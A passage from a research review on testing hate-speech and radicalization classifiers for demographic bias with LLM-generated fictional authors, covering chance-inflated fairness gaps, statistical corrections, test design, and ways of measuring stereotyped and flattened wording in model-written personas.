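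The generator was an open model with 13 billion parameters, which its developers had trained without the usual safeguards. The prompt contained the profile but no sample posts, because the researchers had no labelled posts with known author demographics and thought samples would make the model more likely to invent inaccurate or incoherent people.

Two linguists, who had already relabelled much of the real data, labelled the generated posts. This is safer than copying the label from the profile, since a generator told to write as an extremist can still produce a harmless post. Both linguists labelled a sample of 300 texts. In English, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.51 for the level of radicalization and 0.40 for the call for action. The French values were 0.54 and 0.47.

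These figures are moderate, but the English ones are much better than those the same two linguists achieved on real English posts (0.33 and 0.17). In French, the differences from real posts were small and went in both directions. The linguists may have had more practice by then, or the generator may have written English posts that were less ambiguous than real ones.

They reported that the posts generally reflected the profiles but sometimes relied heavily on stereotypical keywords. They also said the generator had trouble distinguishing between ages and didn't always follow the requested language style.

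### Profiles that contradict themselves

Leaving out sample posts doesn't make the profiles coherent. The one profile that Riabi and colleagues print in full gives the author the ethnicity and religion of a group that the author's own political movement persecutes. Such a person may exist, but the ten posts the generator wrote for this profile reflect only the movement, the country and a hobby, not the author's ethnicity or religion. A classifier that flagged these posts couldn't be reacting to either, yet a comparison by ethnicity or religion would count its decisions as evidence of how it treats that group.

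In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested how well language models write as people whose opinions are unusual for their group. They used US survey data to find opinions that are less common in a group than outside it, such as support for more military spending among liberals. They then asked seven models to write statements by people in the group who held the opinion, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported it.

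On average, statements expressed the assigned opinion 9.7 percentage points less often when it was unusual for the group. For political groups, the rates were 75.9% for unusual opinions and 92.5% for typical ones. The models sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion even though the prompt asked for the opposite. Many people hold mixed views. In the survey data, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

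Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a system designed to portray people with conflicting traits, and reports that the system still often reduced them to one consistent type. The paper suggests that training for consistency may be part of the cause, because it penalizes the contradictions that real people have.

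In a bias test, the posts can therefore differ more between groups, and vary less within them, than the profiles specify. For example, a tester may give half of the fictional Catholics left-wing views and still get posts that mostly sound conservative.

### The gaps in English and French

Riabi and colleagues ran three classifiers on the generated posts. The most accurate was XLM-T, a multilingual model that its developers had trained further on 200 million tweets. The researchers counted a prediction of "no call for action" as the favourable decision. The demographic parity difference depends only on the classifiers' predictions, while the equalized odds difference also uses the linguists' labels.

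The table gives the results for XLM-T and the number of groups the researchers list for each attribute. If some profiles left an attribute unspecified, the number includes them as a group.

| Attribute | English groups | English parity | English odds | French groups | French parity | French odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Age | 6 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
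| Political view | 6 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Job | 6 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Religion | 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Place of residence | 12 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Nationality | 14 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Ethnicity | 11 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

In English, the classifier's results for men and women were almost the same. But it labeled one ethnic group's posts as having no call for action 46 percentage points more often than another's, and the equalized odds difference for ethnicity was 0.68. Taken at face value, these gaps are very large. By comparison, Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of about three percentage points in callbacks between white and African American names.

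Conclusions about political view depend on the measure. Political view has some of the smallest gaps in the table, but the researchers also found that macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over the five levels of the label, varied substantially between political views. One possible reason is that macro-F1 penalizes a classifier for rating a strong call for action as a mild one, while the other two measures depend only on whether it detected any call at all.

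The average of the eight parity gaps is larger in French (0.36 against 0.30 in English), which supports Riabi and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier is generally less fair in French. But the average equalized odds gap is slightly larger in English (0.43 against 0.40 in French).

### When the profile helps decide the label

Besides demographics, the profiles usually specify a political view, and 45% of the English profiles and 48% of the French ones are far-right. The list of interests can include hostile opinions, and the example profile printed in the paper directly sets a level of radicalism. The religion field sometimes indicates radicalization too, because the researchers used the value "Islam (Jihadism)" to mark a radicalized person.

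A gap between religions may therefore reflect how many extremists the tester assigned to each. Suppose 80% of one group's posts are radical and 10% of another's are. A perfect classifier would label 20% of the first group's posts and 90% of the second's as non-radical, so the demographic parity difference would be 0.70 even though the classifier made no mistakes.

That classifier would have an equalized odds difference of zero, so the large equalized odds gaps in the table can't come only from unequal numbers of radical posts. If the linguists' labels are right, the tested classifier made more mistakes on some groups' posts than on others'.

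But the equalized odds difference can mislead when some groups' posts are easier to classify. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of explicit calls for action and 60% of vague ones, whoever writes them. If 80% of group A's calls are explicit and only 20% of group B's are, the classifier will detect 88% of group A's calls and 67% of group B's. The gap is 0.21, even though the classifier detects equally explicit calls at the same rate in both groups. A tester could avoid this by comparing groups separately at each of the label's five levels, if there were enough posts at each level.

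Posts can also be hard to classify because they differ from the training data. The classifiers did worse on the generated posts than on real ones, which Riabi and colleagues expected because the two sets differ. If the generator writes one nationality's posts in an especially odd way, the classifier may make more mistakes on them even if it doesn't react to nationality.

Giving every group the same mix of political views would help, but the generator can still link the group to the label. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested models that answer surveys as fictional people and found that changing any demographic detail changed the answers. The paper reports that some of these effects have no support in human data. It warns that a fairness audit using generated data could declare a system unbiased based on demographic effects that the generator invented. An audit could just as easily find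 bias in an unbiased system, because a generator that writes young men as angrier than older women would produce a gap between them even if their profiles were otherwise identical.

### How large a gap chance can produce

A classifier that clears every post with a probability of 0.5, whoever wrote it, has no bias. But if it is tested on ten groups with ten posts each, some groups will have more posts cleared than others by chance. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest clearance rates, and its expected value in this test is about 0.48. It would be about 0.18 with two groups of ten posts, and about 0.15 with ten groups of a hundred.

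Chance inflates the equalized odds difference even more. If half of each group's posts are harmless, each rate depends on only five posts, and the measure takes the larger of two gaps. For the same ten groups, the expected difference is about 0.75. Riabi and colleagues find that their equalized odds gaps are generally larger than their parity gaps, and conclude that the classifier is fairer in how often it labels each group's posts harmless than in its errors. But small samples would produce the same pattern with an unbiased classifier.

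*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found this upward bias in every common summary of group differences it examined. In simulations of 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups, the exaggeration grew with the number of groups because each group got smaller. The paper points out that a tester could wrongly conclude that a classifier is more biased by language than by age just because there are more languages than age brackets. It lists Microsoft's Fairlearn, the software that Riabi and colleagues used, among the tools that compare the largest and smallest values. At the time, Fairlearn didn't report how uncertain the result was.

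In the COUNTER results, attributes with more groups tend to have larger parity gaps. In English, gender, with two groups, has the smallest gap, the three attributes with six groups have gaps of 0.21 to 0.24, and the four with ten or more groups have gaps of 0.32 to 0.46. The rank correlation between the number of groups and the parity gap is 0.91 in English and 0.85 in French. Chance could explain this, but a longer list of groups is also more likely to include one that the classifier really does treat badly. Even so, the ranking is poor evidence that the classifier is more biased by nationality than by gender.

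Some of the English groups are also very small. African Americans, Buddhists and political centrists each make up 1% of the set, which would be ten posts in a set of 1,000. The list has separate entries for "Islam" and "Muslim", and for "European" and "Caucasian". If the researchers kept these entries separate when they computed the gaps, the extra groups made it more likely that some gaps arose by chance.

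The number of fictional people matters as well as the number of posts. Ten posts by one person are much weaker evidence than posts by ten people, because one person's posts share the same opinions and interests. The shares listed for the French set are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 profiles. If there are 50, four of the eight job categories, those with a 2% share, contain one person each. The largest gap in French, 0.60 for job, could then come from comparing two fictional people.

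The French age gap of 0.48 is especially hard to believe. The linguists said that the generator had trouble distinguishing between ages, and a classifier can't react to an age that the posts don't show. Likely explanations are chance and the other ways that profiles of different ages happened to differ.

### Correcting for chance

Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the groups' rates instead of the gap between the largest and the smallest. They prefer the variance because a simple formula gives the part that chance contributes, so the tester can subtract it:

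corrected variance = variance of Yₖ − average of Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ

Here Yₖ is the observed rate in group k, such as the share of its posts that were cleared, and nₖ is the number of posts used to calculate that rate. In the example with ten groups of ten, chance produces a variance of about 0.025, and the correction removes about 90% of it.

The tester also needs to know how uncertain the corrected figure is. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data many times and recalculates the result for each one. But drawing from a sample adds a second layer of random variation to the first, so the correction has to be larger. For each new sample, Lum and colleagues subtract the average of

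2Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ − Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ²

where Yₖ is now the rate in the new sample. This is nearly twice the original correction.

They tested this on simulated data with 100 groups of 50 people and no true difference between the groups. A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. In 1,000 trials, intervals from the uncorrected variance never contained it, and neither did intervals that used the first correction alone. With the double correction, 99.7% did. When the groups did differ, the true value fell within 15.4% of the uncorrected intervals, 67.6% of those with the first correction alone, and 94.9% of those with the double correction.

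The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the people in their test data. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in the true positive rate between races and between ages, but after the double correction the intervals included zero.

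If a classifier clears all ten of a group's generated posts, the formula puts the contribution of chance to that group's rate at zero, which is clearly too low for so few posts. The formula also assumes that the posts are independent, so a tester with several posts per profile should resample whole profiles instead of single posts. If a group has only one profile, no calculation can separate the effect of the group from the effect of that person.

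Testers who prefer to keep the largest gap can check it by shuffling the group labels among the profiles many times and recalculating the largest gap after each shuffle. An original gap of 0.45 is weak evidence of bias if it is no larger than most of the shuffled ones. This check accounts for the number and size of the groups, but it doesn't show whether an unusually large gap comes from the group itself or from something correlated with it.

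### Choosing the group separately from the content

A better design would set the content of each post before choosing its fictional author. The tester would write a list of briefs that specify the subject, the political view and whether the post urges anyone to act. One brief might be for a complaint about bus fares, and another for an invitation to a protest about them. The tester would use each brief the same number of times for every demographic group, with a different fictional author each time. Annotators who can't see the profiles would then check whether the posts fit their intended labels.

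With ten groups and a true rate of 0.5, testers need about 950 independent posts per group to bring the gap expected by chance down to 0.05, which may be far more than most of them expect. Using fewer groups would help more than writing longer profiles, because most details added to a profile can also lead the generator to change the content.

Keeping the subject the same makes the test less realistic, because people from different groups write about different things. A tester could run a second version in which the fictional people choose their own subjects. If the gap appears only in the second version, the classifier is probably reacting more to subjects than to ways of writing. This may still harm the people who write about those subjects, but it would need a different remedy.

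*Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) describes a tool that handles part of this. Software draws each person's attributes from probabilities that the tester sets, and a language model then turns them into text. The tester can therefore keep the model from, for example, making most of the nurses women. A separate check requires the text to state or clearly imply at least 90% of the attributes. Text written from a profile with 14 attributes could still omit one, possibly the one under test.

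The tool also uses a language model to find and discard contradictory or very improbable profiles. This removes profiles such as a 15-year-old surgeon, but it could also bring back the correlations that the random draw was meant to prevent. If the model flags conservative atheists as improbable, religion and politics will be correlated again in the remaining profiles. A tester should compare the correlations between attributes before and after this step.

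Other researchers make profiles more realistic by starting from real data. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) drew 10,000 initial profiles to match the US census and reduced them to 300, which it used to describe victims of online harassment. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) had language models write profiles from real people's posts on the social network Bluesky, and these matched human survey answers better than profiles from earlier methods. Both approaches suit simulating a population better than testing for bias, because a realistic sample contains few members of small groups and keeps the real links between group, politics and topic.

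*HALF* (2025) keeps the content fixed much more strictly. To test models that screen social media posts for suicide risk, it used a language model to remove explicit demographic cues from each post, then created 18 versions by adding every combination of gender, ethnicity and age group through a fixed template. Each group gets the same posts, so differences in content can't explain a gap between groups. However, the template only states the author's demographics, and the post doesn't otherwise sound like someone with that profile.

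### Later studies with fictional authors

Two later studies also had language models write posts as fictional people, though neither repeats the COUNTER test with a better design. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can guess a person's age, gender, social class and politics from their X account. They created 48 accounts, one for each combination of four ages, two genders, three social classes and two political views, and GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each.

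This design varies the attributes independently, but the platform suspended 21 of the 48 accounts. The remaining 27 did not cover every combination, so differences between men and women could partly reflect which accounts were suspended. The models showed some gender and political biases on these accounts, but the biases largely disappeared on real accounts from a survey of 1,384 people. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the models do worse on accounts with little activity.

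Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, produced 791,000 labelled texts to improve hate-speech detectors. They selected 2,285 fictional speakers and had eight models write positive and negative statements about 34 groups in those speakers' voices. The speakers and groups vary separately, so the statements about a group need not all come from one kind of speaker. But the groups are the subjects or targets of the statements, so the results don't show whether a detector treats authors from different groups unequally.

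Using several generators, as Zhang and colleagues did, also makes a test less dependent on how one model writes. For résumés, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends using a generator from a different model family when the classifier is itself a language model, because a model may favour its own writing.

A tester who finds a gap between groups with whole profiles can follow it up with texts that are identical except for the target. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) warns that audits often confuse a classifier's standards with differences in the wording of each group's test texts. It gave four language models the same hateful sentences with different targets, so the wording couldn't explain differences in the results. One model missed 30 sentences, 22 of which were misogynistic abuse that it classed as personal dislike. The models recognised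 the same abuse as an attack on a group when the target was different.

The tester can run the same follow-up for authors by taking posts from the profile-based test, removing any mention of the author's group, and adding each group's name in turn. If the gap remains, the classifier is reacting to the stated group. If it disappears, the original gap probably came from how the generator wrote each group's posts. Those posts could reflect a dialect that people in the group really use, or a caricature of them.

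## How stereotyped wording is defined and measured

The linguists who labelled the COUNTER posts noticed stereotypical keywords by eye, but counting them requires a definition. Stereotyped wording consists of words or themes that are widely associated with a group and that appear more often in generated texts than in texts by members of the group. A tester therefore has to compare a post with what people in the group write to decide whether it is a caricature or a real way of writing.

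Researchers define stereotypes in different ways. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) starts from psychologist Gordon Allport's definition of a stereotype as an exaggerated belief associated with a category. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) defines stereotypes as traits known to be broadly associated with a group in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies. A tester can count how often a word appears, but deciding whether it reinforces a hierarchy requires interpretation.

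Stereotyped wording is easy to confuse with three other properties of a set of texts.

| Property | Meaning | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Group cue | Something from which a reader or classifier can infer the group | The same text with and without it |
| Accurate group difference | Members of the group really do use the word more than other people | The group's own writing and other people's |
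| Stereotyped wording | The generator overuses something that people believe about the group | Generated texts for the group and the group's own writing |
| Flattening | Generated texts for the group are too much alike | The variety in the generated texts and in the group's own writing |

One word can fit several of these categories. "Hijab" is a group cue in any post by a fictional Muslim woman. Some Muslim women write about wearing one and few other people do, so the difference between the groups is accurate. But if real Muslim women mentioned a hijab in 2% of their posts and the generator mentioned one in half of the posts it wrote as Muslim women, the word would also be stereotyped wording. If the generated posts also had the same tone and the same few subjects, the generator would have flattened the group.

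The definition of stereotyped wording includes compliments. Cheng and colleagues found that "resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in generated descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. The words are flattering, but they repeat the stereotype of the strong Black woman, which earlier research has linked to psychological distress and poor health.

Stereotyped wording can also include true details. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists "abuela" (grandmother) among the words that set generated Hispanic people apart. Many Hispanic people have an abuela, and a single text that mentions her is believable. The problem only becomes visible across a set of texts, when far more of the fictional people mention her than real people would.

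Wording that deliberately reverses a stereotype is harder to classify. Among GPT-3.5's distinctive words, "independent" appeared only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these words come from attempts to reduce bias. They argue that the wording still sets the group apart, because mentioning independence only for women implies that it is worth remarking on in a woman. The underlying belief is that women are usually dependent, and it ties the theme of managing on one's own to women. If real women seldom raise that theme when they describe themselves, it makes sense to count "independent" as stereotyped wording.

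### Marked Personas

Earlier tests for stereotypes mostly relied on fixed lists of beliefs or prepared sentences. Cheng and colleagues instead looked for the words that distinguished one group's texts from another's. Their method is named after the idea in linguistics that people tend to leave the default unstated and mark departures from it, so American texts usually mention a person's race only if the person isn't white.

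The researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to describe imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Please describe yourself." They combined five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and white) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary) into 15 groups. Each model wrote 90 descriptions for each group, 15 for each of six prompts, for a total of 2,700 across both models.

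One of the prompts told the model to convince readers that a member of the group had written the text, without saying so. Cheng and colleagues conceded that this arguably encourages stereotypes, but most of their other prompts had no such instruction, and they found no statistically significant differences between prompts in the distribution of the top words. People who build bias tests should still be wary of that prompt, because many of them want posts that signal a group without naming it.

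Marked words are the words that are significantly more frequent in one group's texts than in the texts for a reference group. Cheng and colleagues used white people as the reference for race and men as the reference for gender. They compared word frequencies with a method that the political scientists Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn published in 2008. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, who used it too, write out the score for each word:

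z = [ln((c₁ + p) / (N₁ − c₁ + P − p)) − ln((c₂ + p) / (N₂ − c₂ + P − p))] / √(1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p))

Here c₁ is the number of times the word appears in the group's texts, and N₁ is the total number of words in them. c₂ and N₂ are the same counts for the reference group. The numerator is the difference between the word's log-odds in the two sets of texts, and the denominator is the standard error of that difference. The word is marked if z is above 1.96, the usual cutoff for 95% confidence.

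The counts p and P form what statisticians call an informative Dirichlet prior. They come from a background set of texts, in which the word appears p times among P words, and the formula adds them to both groups' counts. Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset as the background, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used the full dataset. Without the prior, a word that never appeared in the reference texts would have an infinite log-odds difference, however rare it was.

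Take a group and a reference group with 10,000 words of text each, and a background of 50,000 words.

| | "resilience" | "crown" |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the group's texts | 30 | 3 |
| Count in the reference texts | 5 | 0 |
| Count in the background | 25 | 2 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Standard error | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| z | 2.7 | 1.1 |

"Resilience" is a marked word and "crown" isn't, even though "crown" has the larger difference in log-odds, because three uses of "crown" are too few to rule out chance. With ten times as much text and the same frequencies, the z-score for "crown" would rise to 3.5 and it would be marked too. The number of marked words grows with the amount of text, so counts from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable.

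For a combined group such as Black women, a word counts as marked only if it passes the test against both all the white people and all the men. This rule is meant to find words specific to the combination, but it also selects some that aren't. For example, "her" is a marked word for Black women because only a third of the white people in the dataset are women.

GPT-4's marked words included recognisable stereotypes, such as "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped" for Asian women and "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women. Texts about Middle Eastern people mentioned religion and headscarves, and texts about nonbinary people focused on gender, identity and norms. "Culture" and "heritage" distinguished texts about several non-white groups, while the words for white people were mostly plain ones, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles".

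A marked word is only a candidate for stereotyped wording. The method compares texts generated for one group with those generated for another, so it doesn't show whether a difference is exaggerated or accurate. For example, "curly" is a marked word for Black people, and many Black people do have curly hair. The tester also has to choose the reference group in advance, which is difficult for an attribute such as religion, where the default varies by country.

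### What word lists and classifiers can detect

To compare the models with people, Cheng and colleagues drew on *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal* (Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea, 2022). In that study, white and Black Americans described themselves, then imagined being of the other race and described themselves again. Of the four kinds of text, white participants' descriptions of themselves as Black contained the most stereotypes and generalisations.

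So people also stereotype when they write as somebody else, as a generator always must. This makes imagined descriptions the fairer comparison for judging whether models stereotype more than people do. Self-descriptions matter more for a bias test, because a classifier in real use will mostly process text from people writing as themselves.

Cheng and colleagues gave the models the same prompt and counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white people. The models' texts were more stereotyped than the human ones by this measure. But GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of stereotypes about Black people in its texts about white people than in its texts about Black people, because the list includes "tall" and "athletic", which the model often used to describe white men.

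The lists also failed because they missed some flattering stereotypes. The generated texts contained none of the insults on the Black list, such as "criminal", "lazy" and "violent", and used only its more flattering words. The list could not detect the stereotype in a passage about hair as a crown that generations of strong Black women have handed down. A model that has learned to avoid insults can score well on such a list and still keep describing Black women in the same stereotyped way.

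Filters for negative language have the same weakness. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a standard tool to score the sentiment of generated and human-written self-descriptions from −1 to +1. The generated texts were more positive on average for every group. For Hispanic people, they averaged 0.94, compared with 0.74 for the human-written texts.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise the groups from word frequencies alone. They first removed pronouns and explicit references to race, ethnicity and gender. The classifier's accuracy was 96% on GPT-4's texts and 92% on GPT-3.5's.

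These accuracy figures should be compared with a baseline. For each group, the classifier decided whether a text belonged to that group or to any of the others. If accuracy is the share of these decisions it got right, a classifier that always answered "no" for one of the 15 combined groups would score 93%. The texts also still mentioned eye colour and hair texture, which do differ between groups. So the result is good evidence that deleting a group's name leaves many other cues in the text, but weak evidence that those cues are stereotypes.

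### Caricature on a given topic

A request for a self-description invites the writer to talk about identity, but the posts in a bias test are usually about something else, and references to identity can displace that topic. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) designed CoMPosT to measure this kind of caricature through two components. Individuation is how easily a classifier can tell a fictional person's texts on a topic from an unspecified person's texts on the same topic. Exaggeration is how far the texts lean towards language typical of that kind of person in general, and away from the language of the topic.

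A caricature scores high on both recognisability and exaggeration. A nurse's complaint about hospital parking may be easy to recognise because it mentions night shifts, but its exaggeration is low if it is still about parking. If a fictional Catholic's complaint about parking turns into a reflection on faith, both scores are high. CoMPosT suits social media posts better than a list of marked words does. Like the list, though, it compares generated texts with each other, so it can't measure how often real Catholics bring faith into such a complaint.

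### Comparing generated people with real ones

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared models' answers directly with those of real people. They asked 126 Americans six open questions about themselves, including what an average day was like and what they wanted from life. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each person. Each model did so four times per person, with prompts that ranged from race alone to a full profile with age, sex, occupation, country of birth and relationship status. This produced 1,512 fictional people.

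The marked words for the generated Black people included "atlanta", "resilience", "justice" and "jazz", while those for the real Black participants included "skills", "analytical", "career" and "friendly". Race stayed prominent even when the model had a full profile. One participant, a Black woman in her early fifties who manages engineering projects, wrote about her five children, her volunteering and her many doctor visits. Given her full profile, GPT-4o wrote about resilience and about often being the only woman and person of colour in the room.

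The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because every prompt stated the person's race while nobody reminded the participants of theirs. People told to answer "as a 52-year-old Black woman" might also have written more about race. This difference can't easily explain the results for full profiles, though, because those prompts stated the occupation and relationship status just as plainly.

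Testers also need the human texts to judge whether a generator's wording is stereotyped or accurate. In those texts, the words that set the Asian participants apart included "math", "anime" and "games". A reviewer who saw these words in generated texts would probably call them stereotypes, but a generator that used them as often as the participants did would be accurate. Only 26 participants were Asian, so a few enthusiasts could have put those words on the list. A reliable reference needs many more people.

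### Changing the prompt

How much a model stereotypes depends partly on how the prompt presents the person. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine kinds of prompt on five open models and the same kind of 15 groups that Cheng and colleagues used. The prompts combined three formats with three ways of conveying the group:

- The format was a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person request ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or an interview in which the person has already answered questions about race and gender.
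- The prompt conveyed the group with an ordinary phrase, with labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or with a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

Five models wrote self-descriptions and short social media bios for fictional characters. With every model, names and the interview format led to the fewest marked words in the self-descriptions. Fewer characters mentioned their heritage or culture, and fewer Black characters were described as resilient. Names and interviews also tended to make the texts for each group more varied, though not with two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

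The smaller effect may partly reflect models' failure to recognise the group rather than less stereotyping, as with the weak names in Tamkin and colleagues' test. Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes mistook surnames associated with Black Americans for French ones, and described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

The interview format is more convincing because it can reduce marked words even when it states the group outright. It also brought some survey answers closer to those of real groups. For OLMo 2 7B, the model that best matched real groups' answers, the average distance from those answers fell from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt was an interview that stated the group. Random answers would score 0.25. Using names brought no such improvement for that model. The interview format therefore looks like the safer choice for a bias test, though Lutz and colleagues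 had no human self-descriptions to compare with and note that not every marked word reflects a stereotype.

Models also sometimes stopped writing English, although every prompt was in English. This happened in up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic people and at most 0.8% of those for other racial groups. It almost never happened when the prompts used names. A tester who didn't check for it would be comparing languages as well as ethnic groups.

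A model can also infer a group from a trait, so leaving the group out of the prompt doesn't solve the problem. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and let them choose the demographics of a fictional person for each set. When the researchers changed the answers to produce the maximum score for "psychoticism", the non-binary share of GPT-4o's fictional people rose from 29% to 89%. GPT-3.5 showed no such shift, but about 90% of its fictional people were women in every condition.

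### Inkblots and survey answers

Self-descriptions make it hard to separate a stereotype from a real difference, because people's lives differ by group. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people images with no established meaning, abstract paintings and Rorschach inkblots, and asking for three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each image brought to mind. Other participants predicted how two contrasting groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or men and women, would answer. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks, answering the direct questions as a member of a group ("You are a Republican").

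The researchers then had a language model guess the group from the words alone. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o mini's guesses, in percent.

| Who answered | Party, direct answers | Party, predictions | Gender, direct answers | Gender, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.3 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5 | 90.4 | 50.9 | 84.9 |
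| Llama 3.2 11B | 64.0 | 79.3 | 59.9 | 90.4 |

Real Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the images. People who predicted the groups' answers exaggerated the difference, and the models exaggerated it far more. Zhao and colleagues call the models' behaviour "hallucination" because the predicted differences had little to do with the direct answers. Before making their predictions, both people and models were falsely told that research had found significant differences between the groups, so the figures probably overstate how much either would exaggerate without being told this.

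The wording of an instruction may therefore matter a great deal. "Write a post as a Republican" resembles the direct task, while "write a post that readers will recognise as a Republican's" resembles the prediction task. The inkblot results may understate the difference for ordinary posts, though, because party has no obvious connection to inkblots but many connections to the news.

Survey answers offer a more precise comparison, because researchers know how real groups answered the same questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. The surveys covered social attitudes in the United States and values in 63 countries. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers a demographic attribute explains:

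η² = variation between groups / total variation

η² ranges from 0, where a person's group gives no information about the answer, to 1, where the group determines the answer. The researchers' stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the real η². It is positive when the model treats the attribute as more informative than it is.

One question was whether it is better for everyone if the man earns the living and the woman looks after the home. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers and 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to about 67% in the models'. These are extreme cases. On the US questions, the median index ranged from 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the model and the prompt, so the models' percentage was typically 3 to 10 points higher than the real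 one.

More capable models did no better. With prompts that asked for a single answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on both surveys, and Llama 70B had a higher one than Llama 8B. Much stronger models have come out since, but these results don't suggest that capability alone will solve the problem.

### How models can exaggerate and flatten at once

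Chen and colleagues present their finding as the opposite of the common worry that models flatten groups. They use "flatten" to mean that the differences between groups disappear. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, had found a loss of variety within each group when they tested four models against 3,200 participants from 16 demographic identities. They also call this flattening, but the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

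A model can lose variety within groups while exaggerating the differences between them. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement. The gap is 10 points, and group membership explains 1% of the variation in answers. Even if a model's estimates of these percentages are exact, always giving the most likely answer for each group will make everyone in the first group agree and everyone in the second disagree. The gap is then 100 points, and group membership explains all of the variation because none is left within either group.

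The same thing can happen with words. If mentioning one's heritage is only slightly more typical of one group than of another, a generator that favours typical content may mention it in nearly every text for the first group and hardly any for the second. Each text is plausible, and the generator may have learned the real difference correctly, but the texts as a whole exaggerate it.

This also means η² alone can't show which change has taken place. If the real variation in answers about gender roles is 10 units between political groups and 90 within them, η² is 10%. If the model keeps the 10 units between groups but produces only 5 within them, η² rises to 10/15, or 67%, even though the differences between groups haven't increased.

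Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that both changes occur. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the highest and lowest groups on the US questions was typically 2.3 times the real gap, so the differences between groups grew. The median index was also positive when the models gave a probability for every possible answer, which allows for variety within a group. Always choosing the most likely answer is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

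Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured the variety of texts as the average distance in meaning between them, computed with a language model. When the prompt gave only race, variety was highest in the texts generated for white people (1.68), lower for Black people (1.39) and lowest for American Indian or Alaska Native people (1.10). Real participants' texts scored between 1.86 and 1.97 in every group. The generated texts were therefore less varied than the real ones for all groups, with the smallest gap for white people.

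The same paper calculates a group's "novelty" from the gap between the variety within that group and the variety in the whole dataset. A group can therefore score high just because its texts are alike, and the five groups do rank in exactly opposite order on novelty and within-group variety. The paper interprets the higher novelty of minority groups as a sign that the models make groups too different from one another, but the lists of marked words are better evidence for this.

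Flattening can also occur without exaggeration. When the models in Zhao and colleagues' study described inkblots in the role of Republicans or Democrats, their answers were less varied than people's, but GPT-4o mini's answers hardly differed by party. A test based only on marked words might have found no problem with that model.

Some flattening comes from prompts that say little about the person, since a hundred texts from one short prompt will vary less than texts by a hundred people with different lives. But adding detail helps only a little. In the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, variety across all groups ranged from 1.62 to 1.71 depending on how much the prompt said about the person, compared with 1.91 for the real participants. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a person's own answers to three images before asking about a fourth, and its answers were still more alike than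 people's.

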